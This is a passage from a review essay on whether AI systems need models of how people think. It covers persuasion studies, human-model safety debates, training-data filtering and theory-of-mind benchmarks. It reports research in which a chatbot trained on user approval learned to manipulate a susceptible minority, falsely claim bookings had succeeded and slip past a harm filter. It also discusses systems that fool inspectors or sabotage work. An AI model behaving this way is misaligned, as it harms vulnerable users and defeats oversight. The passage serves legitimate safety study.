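For open-source models, this predictor added over five times as much persuasiveness as tailoring did. It made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So withholding a model of how people in general respond could protect people more than withholding facts about each person. The gain was much smaller for developer-tuned models, possibly because their replies vary less and leave the predictor less to choose from. Part of what the predictor learned was simple, since the replies it chose for the open-source models contained more factual claims.

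The study cannot show how persuasive a system would be if it knew nothing about people, because every model in it had learned from human writing and could read what the participant typed. The 0.43 points are the extra effect of also giving the model a profile. A conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. This might partly reflect the model's ability to respond to the participant, but a conversation also has room for more facts, and the comparison does not separate these two explanations.

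The study also doesn't cover selling, fraud, romance or companionship. Its conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the participants had little to lose. For a lender, knowing that a customer is behind with her rent and ashamed of it is much more useful than knowing her age and political party. Tailoring adds little in an argument about tax policy, but it may add more in settings like these.

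Averages can also hide a large effect on a few people, who may be all a manipulator needs to influence. If tailoring moved 2% of people by an extra 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what the study found. There is no evidence that the gain was this concentrated.

### Learning to target susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that an AI system could learn to target such a minority without anyone intending it. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from users. Other language models played the users and gave each reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on this feedback, then collected more and repeated the process.

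At first, harmful replies could win the approval of every simulated user. Some wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the chatbot learned to give it. Others asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. These users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations exploitable. The chatbot was given hints about each user, such as that one was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, or that another made her own decisions. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the exploitable users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the hints did not mention gullibility. The chatbot learned to sort users by weakness without being asked to, because most users disliked the replies that exploitable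 users liked, so treating the two groups differently earned the most approval.

Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, an inspector who reads 30 random conversations has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of seeing none with a susceptible user. Williams and colleagues found that, at this rate, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy.

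The chatbot's written reasoning was no better as a warning. When the researchers had it reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. A system can therefore describe its concern for a user while encouraging her to harm herself. Because written reasoning can be unfaithful, this doesn't show whether the chatbot's intentions were good or bad.

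The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them approve of harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows what training on approval can do if such users exist and leave recognisable traces, but not how common they are. Similar problems appeared with models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Better training methods would probably find such users more efficiently.

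### Human models as a defence

The bank could arrive at the urgent message without a sophisticated human model. It could send each version to a few thousand customers, count the sign-ups and keep the most successful one, without learning why it worked or what people thought they were signing. A human model that covers what customers understand, as well as whether they sign up, would at least predict the harm. This is the best argument against the proposal to withhold human models. Recognising manipulation means judging whether a message misleads people or exploits a weakness, which depends on what they believe and how they reason.

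The reply is persuasive up to a point, but developers could use an understanding of people to test the system instead of building it into the system, as carmakers do with crash test dummies. The bank could ask a sample of customers to explain the terms back, and reject any message that left too many of them confused. This works less well for a chatbot that writes a new message for every customer.

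Williams and colleagues tested a defence of roughly this kind. They used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it rated as harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. The filter was good at detecting open encouragement of drug use or extreme political views, but often missed subtler harm. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

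A stronger judge might have caught this, but any manipulation that a training filter misses can still earn approval. The chatbot will then tend to learn the kinds the judge is worst at detecting. Adding ordinary safety examples, even up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. The experiment supports using a human model to catch blatant manipulation, but gives little reason to rely on one for the subtle kind.

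Other defences need almost no model of people. A developer can decline to train on users' approval, check factual claims before a chatbot makes them, or limit the length and speed of its replies. In the 2026 experiments, limiting replies to human length and speed reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points. That is about ten times what tailoring added in the 2025 study, though the comparison is rough because the models and issues differed. But participants felt that they had learned less from the slower AI, so the limit would make an honest adviser less useful too.

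A defender who wants a better model of human behaviour could train one on psychology. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *HumanLLM*, using 244 patterns of thought and behaviour drawn from about 12,000 academic papers. Some are personality traits, such as assertiveness. Others are tendencies that arise in particular situations, such as conformity or the "spotlight effect", in which people overestimate how much others notice them. The researchers generated 11,359 scenarios in which several patterns combine or conflict, as when an assertive person has to speak in public, and trained language models to play the characters.

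Another language model scored how well the characters' patterns interacted, on a scale from −100% to 100%. The training raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 54% to 70%, above the 66% scored by a model four times its size without this training. Accurate characters were not always nice. One character defensively blamed outsiders, just as the pattern predicts, but got 5 out of 100 on a conventional measure of character quality because he lacked empathy.

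Wang and colleagues warn that a model that faithfully simulates obedience to authority, reciprocity and conformity has a "heightened capacity for social engineering", which means tricking people into acting against their interests. This is a prediction, because they tested how well their models play characters, not how well they persuade people. Playing someone who defers to authority is also different from exploiting such a person. But a lender could use a realistic simulated customer to test a thousand loan messages before sending one, and a consumer watchdog could use it to find out which messages mislead. Wang and colleagues advise against using their models for automated negotiation, political messaging or manipulating customers, but they have also published the models, data and code, so anyone who downloads them can choose whether to follow that advice.

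## Whether trustworthy AI can be built without models of humans

If a human model helps an AI system manipulate people, developers could try to build systems without one. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant recommended in 2019 that safety researchers put more work into this. They presented their arguments as reasons for caution, not as conclusive. They were mainly concerned about systems that use approval, choices or ratings to learn what people want. Such a system learns what looks good to people, which may differ from what they would want after thinking it over.

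### The loss of an independent check

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an advanced AI that designs a city's transport network. Engineers first test it on invented cities, and its designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. Whether the city should trust it depends partly on how much information the system has about the people who inspect its work.

Suppose that half of the system's designs are good, and that inspectors pass 95% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. If the system knows about trains but nothing about inspectors, a design that passes is good about 90% of the time (0.475/0.525). If the system has instead learned what inspectors overlook, so that its bad designs also pass 95% of the time, an approved design has only a 50% chance of being good, the same as before inspection. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone. If hiding a flaw is easier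 than fixing it, training that rewards approval will favour designs with hidden flaws.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes her mark a weaker measure of what she knows. They concede that avoiding human models would only reduce the problem. Engineers who keep adjusting a system until its designs pass are also selecting for designs that fool them, though the selection pressure is weaker.

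This argument is about models of the people who judge an AI's work. A transport planner has to know when people travel and how far they will walk to a station, but that knowledge is little help in getting a bad design past an inspector. Inspectors are people too, though, and a human model that generalises better is more likely to cover them. Generalisation, which Pavlick's argument requires, therefore makes this danger worse.

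### Near misses

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the worst software bugs have worse consequences in a system that models what people value. If a bug makes a puzzle-solving system pursue puzzles without limit, the system might kill everyone by taking the resources they need. If a bug reverses the goal of a system meant to make people happy, the system would use its model of their values to try to make them miserable.

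OpenAI once had a small accident of this kind while training its language model GPT-2 on people's ratings. A bug reversed the sign of the reward and also reversed a second term in a way that kept the text fluent. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

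It is less clear that near misses are worse on average. A system with no interest in people would have no scruples about threatening them, whereas a system with slightly wrong values might retain enough compassion to hold back. The accident at OpenAI is a good reason to check for reversed signs, but a weaker reason to build systems without models of people.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about blackmail, because threatening people gives a criminal leverage over a system only if the system cares what happens to them. That is true, but anyone who cares about anything runs the same risk, and few people treat it as a reason to stop caring.

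Their remaining worry about bugs is that modelling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a system built to model people might end up manipulating them. One reader replied that a police analyst who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve is not close to building a machine that commits perfect crimes. This reply works for small statistical models. Garrabrant later defined "close" more precisely.

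### Simulated people

A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself have experiences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for mistreating such simulations. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models are more likely than other programs to raise this problem, because the models may share whatever makes people matter morally. To choose a reply to the man with the dog, a system might simulate his reaction to ten possible replies. If the simulations were detailed enough to feel despair, the system might cause a great deal of it while trying to spare him.

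The idea that a model of a human could itself suffer is speculative, and it is implausible for a film recommender's statistics. It is more plausible for a process model that reproduces the steps of someone's thinking, or for a simulated user that convincingly plays a suicidal patient in safety tests. Developers would therefore not avoid the problem by keeping the human model out of the chatbot and using it only for testing.

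Kumar and Garrabrant mention a related technical risk. People pursue goals, so a system that learns to predict them may develop internal parts that pursue goals of their own. They expect human models to increase this risk only slightly.

### What avoidance costs

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a system without a human model is hard to use well. Someone has to turn a goal such as "improve the transport network" into a precise task that doesn't refer to people, and precise specifications usually omit something important. Even abstract puzzles reveal something about the people who wrote them. Copying human thinking may also be the best way to give a system some abilities, but the copied parts may carry information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

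An early reply to their essay described the trade-off between making a system useful and avoiding models of humans in terms of information. Each yes-or-no fact about what people want can halve the number of behaviours a system has to consider, so twenty such facts can reduce a million possibilities to about one. A system that receives many of these facts and interprets them correctly will be very useful, but it will also have learned a lot about people. The trade-off is mild for proving a theorem, which takes few such facts, but severe for planning a funeral, which takes many.

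Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether human modelling is a good idea, then do it very well if it is and not at all if it isn't. This seems too stark, because a crude human model, such as the one behind the rule of asking after recent losses, may be better than none.

### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

In a conversation published in 2021, Garrabrant discussed the question with Rohin Shah, first author on the 2019 paper with experiments on learning people's biases. Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Shah at DeepMind.

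Garrabrant called two kinds of thinking "close" if people inspecting a system's internals would struggle to tell them apart. He thought that after 20 years of work, researchers might be able to tell whether a very capable system was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was trying to help or manipulate them. A ban on thinking about people might therefore be enforceable when a ban on manipulation is not. This argument is better than the one from 2019 because it does not depend on helpful systems accidentally becoming manipulative, but it does require inspection tools that may be decades away.

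Shah agreed that manipulation is harder for a system that knows little about people. But he thought the amount a system learns about them depends mostly on its task. A system that solves physics problems needs to know very little about people, even if people train it.

Garrabrant replied that what the trainers judge also matters. Trainers who mark only the answers to physics problems reveal little about themselves, but if they also judge the reasoning, as many safety proposals require, their judgements contain a lot of information about how people think. Shah accepted this and said he had not appreciated it before. Using numbers he admitted to making up, he guessed that judging the reasoning would give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but a sales system only about 1% more.

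Developers could avoid teaching a system about people by judging only its results, but then they would not oversee its reasoning. The system might get the right answers by methods that nobody understands or would approve of. Shah thought that overseeing a system's reasoning could make it much safer, so he considered the loss of this oversight the main argument against excluding human models.

By the end, Shah and Garrabrant agreed that there are two different risks. A system that knows about people may manipulate them, and a system that works out how to reason without human guidance may reason in dangerous ways. They still disagreed about how well oversight can control the risk of manipulation. Shah was fairly optimistic. Garrabrant was pessimistic enough to want alternatives, though he was not confident that avoiding human models would be safer.

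Garrabrant and Shah also disagreed about what researchers should do. Garrabrant thought there was a small but non-negligible chance that systems without human models could "save the world", and that this was enough to justify research. Shah guessed that a plan based on oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He expected a system's ignorance of humans to protect people if it was somewhat more capable than they are, but not if it was vastly more capable, because it might then look for resources, discover people and quickly learn to deceive them. Garrabrant replied that he did not want to rely on systems without human models forever.

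These are two researchers' guesses, made without data. There is still a good argument for working on some safeguards that do not depend on understanding people, because safeguards that rely on the same human model are likely to fail together. Similarly, a program that reasons exactly as a doctor does will miss the same tumours as the doctor.

### Systems that only do science

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of Garrabrant's idea called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a system only on abstract technical problems and inspect its internals to make sure it modelled nothing outside them. The overview refers readers to Kumar and Garrabrant's essay, *Thoughts on Human Models*, for the reasons to avoid modelling people.

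Predicting protein structure is a good example of what such a system could do. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A program such as DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, and developers can compare its prediction with a shape measured in a laboratory, so the result does not depend on anyone's approval. Proof search is an even clearer example. The program looks for a series of logical steps from the axioms to a theorem, and a separate, simple program checks each step. The checker rejects invalid steps however persuasive they might seem to a person, so Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about independent checks does not apply.

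These systems are counterexamples to the claim that every trustworthy advanced AI needs a model of humans. A biologist can reasonably rely on a protein program that contains no information about its users. Defenders of the claim could reply that "advanced" means "able to do most of what people do", but the claim would then cover only general systems, not powerful specialised ones.

Human concerns still matter when somebody uses the results. Someone has to decide whether to look for a medicine or a poison. A program that designs medicines can predict liver damage from a model of the body, but whether patients will keep taking a tablet that leaves them emotionally numb depends on how they think and feel. Every action changes something, and deciding which changes matter requires some reference to what people care about. This is true even if a system is simply told to have as few side effects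 as possible, as some researchers hope to do. Scientists and regulators can make these decisions themselves for a protein program, but this becomes harder if it produces designs faster than they can assess them.

The overview adds that STEM AI could not do research on aligning AI with people, because that research requires thinking about people. Its discoveries might make powerful AI easier to build without making it any easier to align. A system that thinks only about technical problems might also create another system that thinks about people. But cures for major diseases would be valuable enough to justify a system that could do nothing else.

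*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also mentions narrow knowledge as a way to limit an AI system's power. It proposes an AI that does not pursue goals and could serve as a guardrail, detecting dangerous actions by other systems. This is a different safeguard from keeping an AI ignorant of people. Like the controller in *AI and World Models*, a guardrail that vetoed a chatbot's replies would need a model of humans.

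### What language models learn from text

Language models, unlike protein programs, are first trained to predict human writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that predicting it well requires a model of the people in the text and of the people who wrote it. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a language model has to keep track of the fact that David wants the job and Linda doesn't know it.

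The three researchers published their account on the website of Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots. They say a language model first learns to simulate a wide range of characters. The developer then trains it to reply as one of them, a helpful "Assistant", and this training mostly selects and refines traits the model has already learned to portray.

The account explains some otherwise puzzling results. Language models that learned to put security flaws into code without being asked also began to express a desire to harm people, but this did not happen when the training prompts explicitly requested flawed code. The only obvious connection between writing flawed code and wanting to harm people is that a person who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, while someone who writes flawed code on request may just be following instructions. Researchers found an internal pattern in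 OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controlled this sort of misbehaviour and was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters.

Marks and colleagues do not know how completely their account explains chatbots. Today's tools may be best at finding patterns that match familiar human concepts, which would make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. Training after the initial stage could also, in principle, produce goals that belong to no character, since programs such as AlphaGo Zero learned to pursue a win without any examples of human play.

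If the account is roughly right, a developer could not remove a chatbot's model of humans and leave the rest intact, because the chatbot's own manner, including any kindness it shows, comes from what the language model learned about people. Training on text therefore makes the chatbot somewhat like people and gives it some understanding of them.

AI systems that resemble humans may also be easier to oversee. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous traits in chatbots to look familiar, like ambition or resentment, so researchers could use examples of human behaviour to search for them. This might not work for a system that had taught itself science without human examples. This difference supports Shah's side of the argument, as long as chatbots do not develop less human goals.

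The account also bears on the moral status of simulated people. Marks and colleagues consider it plausible but highly uncertain that AI systems are conscious or matter morally. They recommend treating the Assistant as if it mattered even if it does not, because a model that has learned how people respond to mistreatment may portray the Assistant as resentful, and the chatbot might then sabotage its developer's work. Training the Assistant to deny that it matters could backfire, because the model might infer that the Assistant was lying. This is a prudential reason to treat a character well, and it leaves open whether the character can be harmed.

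### Filtering the training data

Developers could try to filter information about people out of the training text. Recent experiments show that filtering can keep a model from learning about a subject, but they did not test knowledge of people.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep language models ignorant of medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and the most effective version of the method replaced them with a placeholder. An unfiltered model could match the largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, since an unfiltered model then needed about 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored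 close to chance on questions from medical exams. They became slightly worse at biology but showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter used a list of suspicious terms and removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of training. The models did not get worse at unrelated tasks, and they strongly resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, even with 300 million tokens of it. But they could still use dangerous information if the prompt contained it.

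That exception would matter more for knowledge of people, because users reveal something about how they think in almost every message, and a fraudster could paste in a manual on persuasion.

Deciding what to remove would also be much harder. Medicine has a specialised vocabulary, but a reader can learn about ambition and concealment from the story of Linda and David, which uses no technical terms. A filter that removed all such text would delete most fiction, much of the news and nearly every conversation. Even a good mathematics textbook reflects its author's expectations about what students will find confusing.

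Rathi and Radford call filtering imprecise and hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when they deliberately added errors, filtering became much less effective. They also warn that larger models might learn a forbidden subject from the few passages a filter misses. A filter for knowledge about people would probably miss far more than a few passages.

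After Rathi and Radford trained it to refuse medical questions, the model with medical tokens removed from its data refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary questions. They suggest that it had learned to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar material. A chatbot that knew nothing about emotions might similarly learn to pass emotional conversations to a person. But it would probably answer the man with the dog without passing him on, because dog registrations and bank accounts would be familiar.

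Developers already filter training text, but for purposes other than removing information about how people think. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicate passages, sexual content and sensitive personal data from a language model's training text. Deleting names and addresses protects privacy but leaves nearly all the information about how people in general think. In political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a predictor of how people in general would respond increased chatbots' persuasiveness more than facts about the individual did.

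Developers can therefore still avoid human models in systems that learn from protein structures or formal proofs. Kumar and Garrabrant also suggest training in virtual worlds, which would reveal less about people than text and video do. Nobody has shown how to build a broadly capable language model that knows little about people. Shah favours a more modest policy of steering AI development towards physics and engineering instead of sales and marketing. This would reduce the incentive to model people closely, though it would not erase what systems have learned from text.

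### What the demand for generalisation adds

The success of training on text leads to the opposite objection, that requiring a model of humans seems pointless if language models already get one from ordinary training.

Developers may not need to build a separate component for understanding people, as the objection says. But the requirement is for a model that generalises, and predicting text does not guarantee one. In stories, narrators often state what characters are hiding. The narrator tells the reader that David wants the job, but no narrator explains why the man wants to transfer his dog's registration. A model could therefore be good at continuing stories about concealed motives and still miss a concealed motive in a real message.

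Written text also represents some people much better than others. Small children write very little, and people with advanced dementia seldom describe their own experience, so a language model may learn about them mainly from what parents, carers and novelists have written. Accurate prediction of text about dementia is therefore weak evidence that a companion chatbot will understand people who have it. The developer would have to test the chatbot with them to find out whether the model of them it acquired from text is good enough.

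A chatbot may also fail to use what its underlying language model has learned about people. A model might well predict a suicide when asked to continue a novel in which a man gives away his dog and closes his bank account. The same model, trained to act as a brisk and efficient assistant, might send a checklist to a man who asks for help doing those things. Developers therefore have to test whether the finished chatbot uses this understanding when someone writes to it, as well as testing the underlying model.

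## Tests of reasoning about beliefs and feelings

Many tests of whether a language model understands people began as tests for children. The best known is the false-belief test, in which the test-taker must predict what someone who has the facts wrong will think or do. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classic item. A woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, and the test-taker must say what she thinks is in the bag.

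The answer is chocolate, and a reader can work it out in three steps:

1. The bag contains popcorn, but the woman doesn't know this.
2. She has seen the label and not the contents.
3. She has no reason to doubt the label, so she believes it.

Young children tend to answer "popcorn", because they assume she knows what they know. They usually begin to pass between the ages of four and six. The test only works if the belief is false, because if the bag held chocolate, a child could answer correctly just by saying what was in it.

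De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, adopt two conditions for a valid test. The character's mental state must differ from the test-taker's own, and the test-taker must not be able to pass using a process simpler than theory of mind. The popcorn item meets the first condition. The second is hard to guarantee for a language model, which may have been trained on many versions of the item or may have learned a rule such as "if the story mentions a label, answer with the label". *ToMBench* (2024) calls such shortcuts "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements.

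A correct answer therefore shows that the model did not simply report what is in the bag, but it does not show how the model avoided that mistake or whether it would consider a belief without being asked.

### Changing the story slightly

One way to detect a memorised answer is to change a detail of the question so that the correct answer reverses. In a common false-belief test, a woman finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the question is what she believes is inside. In 2023, Ullman made the bag transparent, so the woman could see the popcorn and no longer had a false belief. GPT-3.5 failed many altered items of this sort after passing the originals.

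De Haan and colleagues gave newer models both standard and altered stories. The standard ones included second-order versions, which ask what one character thinks another believes. Ullman's altered stories were public and might have been in the models' training data, so the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles. Most of the models were "reasoning models", which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. The scores below are shares of the available marks, and the altered questions are split into the four that nearly every model failed and the other ten:

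| Model | Standard stories | Ten altered questions | Four hardest altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 85% | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 83% | 90% | 0% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 100% | 70% | 0% |

Models now perform similarly on the standard stories but differ on the altered ones. In one altered story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes "nike shoes" on the label and then reads it. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that he had packed the box himself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new form of theory of mind.

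In one of the four hardest questions, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu will look on the chest. But a flower on top of a suitcase is presumably in plain view, so Adu would see it as he walked in. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they cannot picture the room. Claude's remark also fits another explanation, that it recognised a well-known story and gave the usual answer. In a text conversation, a habit of treating new cases as familiar ones would matter much more than an inability to picture rooms, because the man's message looks like an ordinary request for paperwork.

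Fourteen questions are too few to show how often models make such mistakes, and these models date from 2025 or earlier. But earlier research found the same general pattern. According to the summary in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), models respond to what characters believe, but less well than people do, and small changes to the story worsen their performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes harder tests with questions that could not have been in the training data. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did only slightly better than chance on them.

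Other tests require the model to act. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models have to plan and take actions that bring about a particular belief in someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high when the belief was false as when it was true. For example, a 90% success rate with true beliefs would correspond to about 59% with false ones. People also found false beliefs harder to bring about.

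### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

A person who notices that her opponent always plays rock will start playing paper. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that we can't assume a language model that notices the pattern will also adapt to it. They distinguish "literal theory of mind", the ability to predict other people's behaviour, which is all that most tests measure, from "functional theory of mind", the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to theirs.

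They demonstrate the difference with rock, paper, scissors. A win earns +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The opponent picks one move and repeats it for 100 rounds. The researchers ask the model to predict the opponent's moves and, separately, to choose its own. They measure its play by its regret per round,

regret = (1/*T*) Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ),

where *T* is the number of rounds, *r*ₜ is what the model earned in round *t*, and *r*\*ₜ is what the best possible player would have earned. Against an opponent who always plays rock, paper has a regret of 0, rock 1 and scissors 2. Choosing at random therefore gives an average regret of 1.

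| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that counts past moves | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted almost all of its opponent's moves but played about as badly as someone choosing at random. It earned about 3 points over 100 rounds, when acting on its predictions would have earned about 95. Mixing the three moves evenly works poorly against an opponent who always makes the same move, though it is the textbook strategy against one who might exploit any pattern.

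When the researchers told a later model, Llama 3 70B, exactly what its opponent was about to do, its regret was still 0.24. The counting program did better, even though it had to learn from scratch. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the models have trouble reasoning over a long record of past rounds.

By contrast, the DeepSeek reasoning model played almost perfectly but predicted poorly. Its play got worse against opponents who adapted to its moves, with its regret rising to 0.91.

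One objection Riemer and colleagues consider is that prediction may be enough for a system that only advises, such as one that forecasts customers' reactions for a manager who makes the decisions. They accept this, but point out that people often decide how much freedom to give a system by how well they expect it to act. Another objection is that a little extra training would fix the models' performance in these games. They agree that it probably would, but reply that most chatbot services do not retrain the model for each user, so it has to adapt within the conversation.

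These models are now old, and beating a predictable opponent is very different from helping a person in distress. The game is useful because its simplicity rules out an ambiguous question as the cause of the failure. A similar gap has appeared in tests that use stories. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) cites a test called SimpleToM, on which GPT-4 scored about 90% on questions about mental states, 50% on predicting behaviour and 15% on judging it. For example, a model might correctly say that a shopper doesn't know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, then predict that she will complain about it before paying.

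### Whether better test scores improve conversations

If story tests measured what matters in conversation, training that raised the scores should make chatbots better to talk to. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, checked this with four techniques:

- "Foresee and reflect" instructs the model to anticipate what the user will need next.
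- "Perspective-taking" instructs it to work out what the user knows, wants and may have misunderstood.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains it on theory-of-mind stories with their answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewards it for answering such stories correctly.

They applied these techniques to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, but could not use reinforcement learning on GPT-4o. On one set of stories, the techniques they tested raised scores by 2 to 5 percentage points. On another, reinforcement learning raised Llama's score from 61% to 81%, but perspective-taking slightly lowered both models' scores.

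They then tested the models on four datasets of realistic tasks. Two had tasks with measurable results, such as solving maths problems, writing code or editing documents with a user. None of the techniques produced a statistically significant improvement on these. On ChatBench, which turns exam questions into conversations, GPT-4o scored 83.2% without any technique and between 82.6% and 83.4% with one. Llama scored 71.4% without a technique and between 69.6% and 71.0% with one. Fine-tuning lowered Llama's physics score by 6.6 points.

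The other two datasets covered counselling and emotional support, and here the techniques did help GPT-4o. Its average counselling score, across qualities such as listening, empathy and safety, rose from 7.37 to 7.58 with either of the two instructions. Llama's results were mixed. Reinforcement learning, which had raised its story score by 20 points, barely changed its average counselling score and lowered its scores for ethical conduct, from 5.85 to 5.50 in counselling and from 5.92 to 5.52 in emotional support.

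Gong and colleagues also recruited 100 people, who each chose a topic that mattered to them, such as a job crisis or academic pressure. In each of three rounds, they ranked anonymous replies from different versions of one model, and the conversation continued from their favourite. Perspective-taking had the best average rank for both models, but the differences were tiny. For GPT-4o, it averaged 2.43 (1 is best, 4 is worst), compared with 2.53 for the unmodified model. Agreement among participants, measured from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama. Neither result was statistically significant. Llama with reinforcement learning came first in 11% of rankings, compared with 19% for the unmodified Llama.

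Gong and colleagues suggest that the models already understood people well enough for most of these tasks, or that participants wanted different things. The design may also have hidden some benefits. Because the conversation always continued from the winning reply, no version could guide its own separate conversation, and a question that proved useful only two turns later would have received little credit. The study covers two older models, so it cannot show that better theory of mind never helps, but it weakens the assumption that users will benefit when a developer raises a model's scores on story-based tests.

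### Deciding what somebody feels

Tests of emotion recognition often closely resemble tests of belief. The model has to identify what someone feels from a story, message or picture, and it is difficult to decide which answer to count as right.

A writer can make a fictional character's feelings definite by deciding what they are. In one of the "strange stories" that de Haan and colleagues used, a boy is cleaning the kitchen for his father when a pack of flour bursts all over it. The father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" The expected answer is that he is being sarcastic. Claude and Grok 3 mini considered sarcasm but answered that the father had not yet seen the mess, and they lost marks. All the models got full marks on stories about lies, white lies, jokes, pretence and misunderstandings.

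A message from a real person has no such author, so test-makers can ask several people to label it and treat the most common label, or the average rating, as correct. This works well when the feeling is obvious, but when it is hidden, the test measures agreement with the raters. If the man with the dog writes so calmly that every rater labels him "neutral", a model that detects his despair will lose a mark. Using experts does not fully solve this, since those who labelled crisis messages for *Between Help and Harm* often disagreed with one another.

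Asking people what they feel gives better evidence than having others label their old messages, although people may not know what they feel or may not want to say. Asking also takes more work, because the test-maker has to reach them at the time, while anyone can label the messages later. Emotions receive less attention than beliefs. Yin and colleagues cite a finding that 75.5% of theory-of-mind measures cover only beliefs.

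Empathy tests usually have raters, or another language model, score how warm, attentive or understanding a reply seems, rather than checking a label. In Gong and colleagues' counselling test, perspective-taking raised GPT-4o's empathy score from 6.52 to 6.91, one of the largest gains in the study, while participants talking about their own troubles barely preferred the perspective-taking version in their rankings. Both measures reflect approval, but their results differed.

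Approval is weak evidence of understanding because people can like a reply for reasons that have nothing to do with the person it addresses. The reply "Losing a job can shake anyone, and it makes sense to want things in order" would probably score well whether the man was emigrating or planning to kill himself, because it commits the chatbot to no view of him. Users' own approval is also unreliable because people like being agreed with, as the experiments on sycophancy showed. A user can even feel deeply understood by a chatbot that has misread him in the way he hoped.

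A more direct test would assess the chatbot's estimate of what a person feels and wants separately from its reply. The person would first record his feelings and wants privately. Before replying, the chatbot would record its estimate where he could not see it. Researchers could compare the estimate with his record and check whether the reply reflected the estimate. They could also recruit two people who open with nearly the same request for different reasons, and see whether the chatbot's questions reveal those reasons.

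### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. As a language model reads a story, it represents the text at each point as a long list of numbers, *h*. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read one fact from this list. To find out whether the model represents what the woman believes about the bag, researchers proceed roughly as follows:

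1. They collect many stories in which they know what the character believes, and record *h* for each.
2. They find weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w*·*h* + *b* is positive when she believes the bag holds chocolate and negative when she believes it holds popcorn.
3. They test the formula on new stories.
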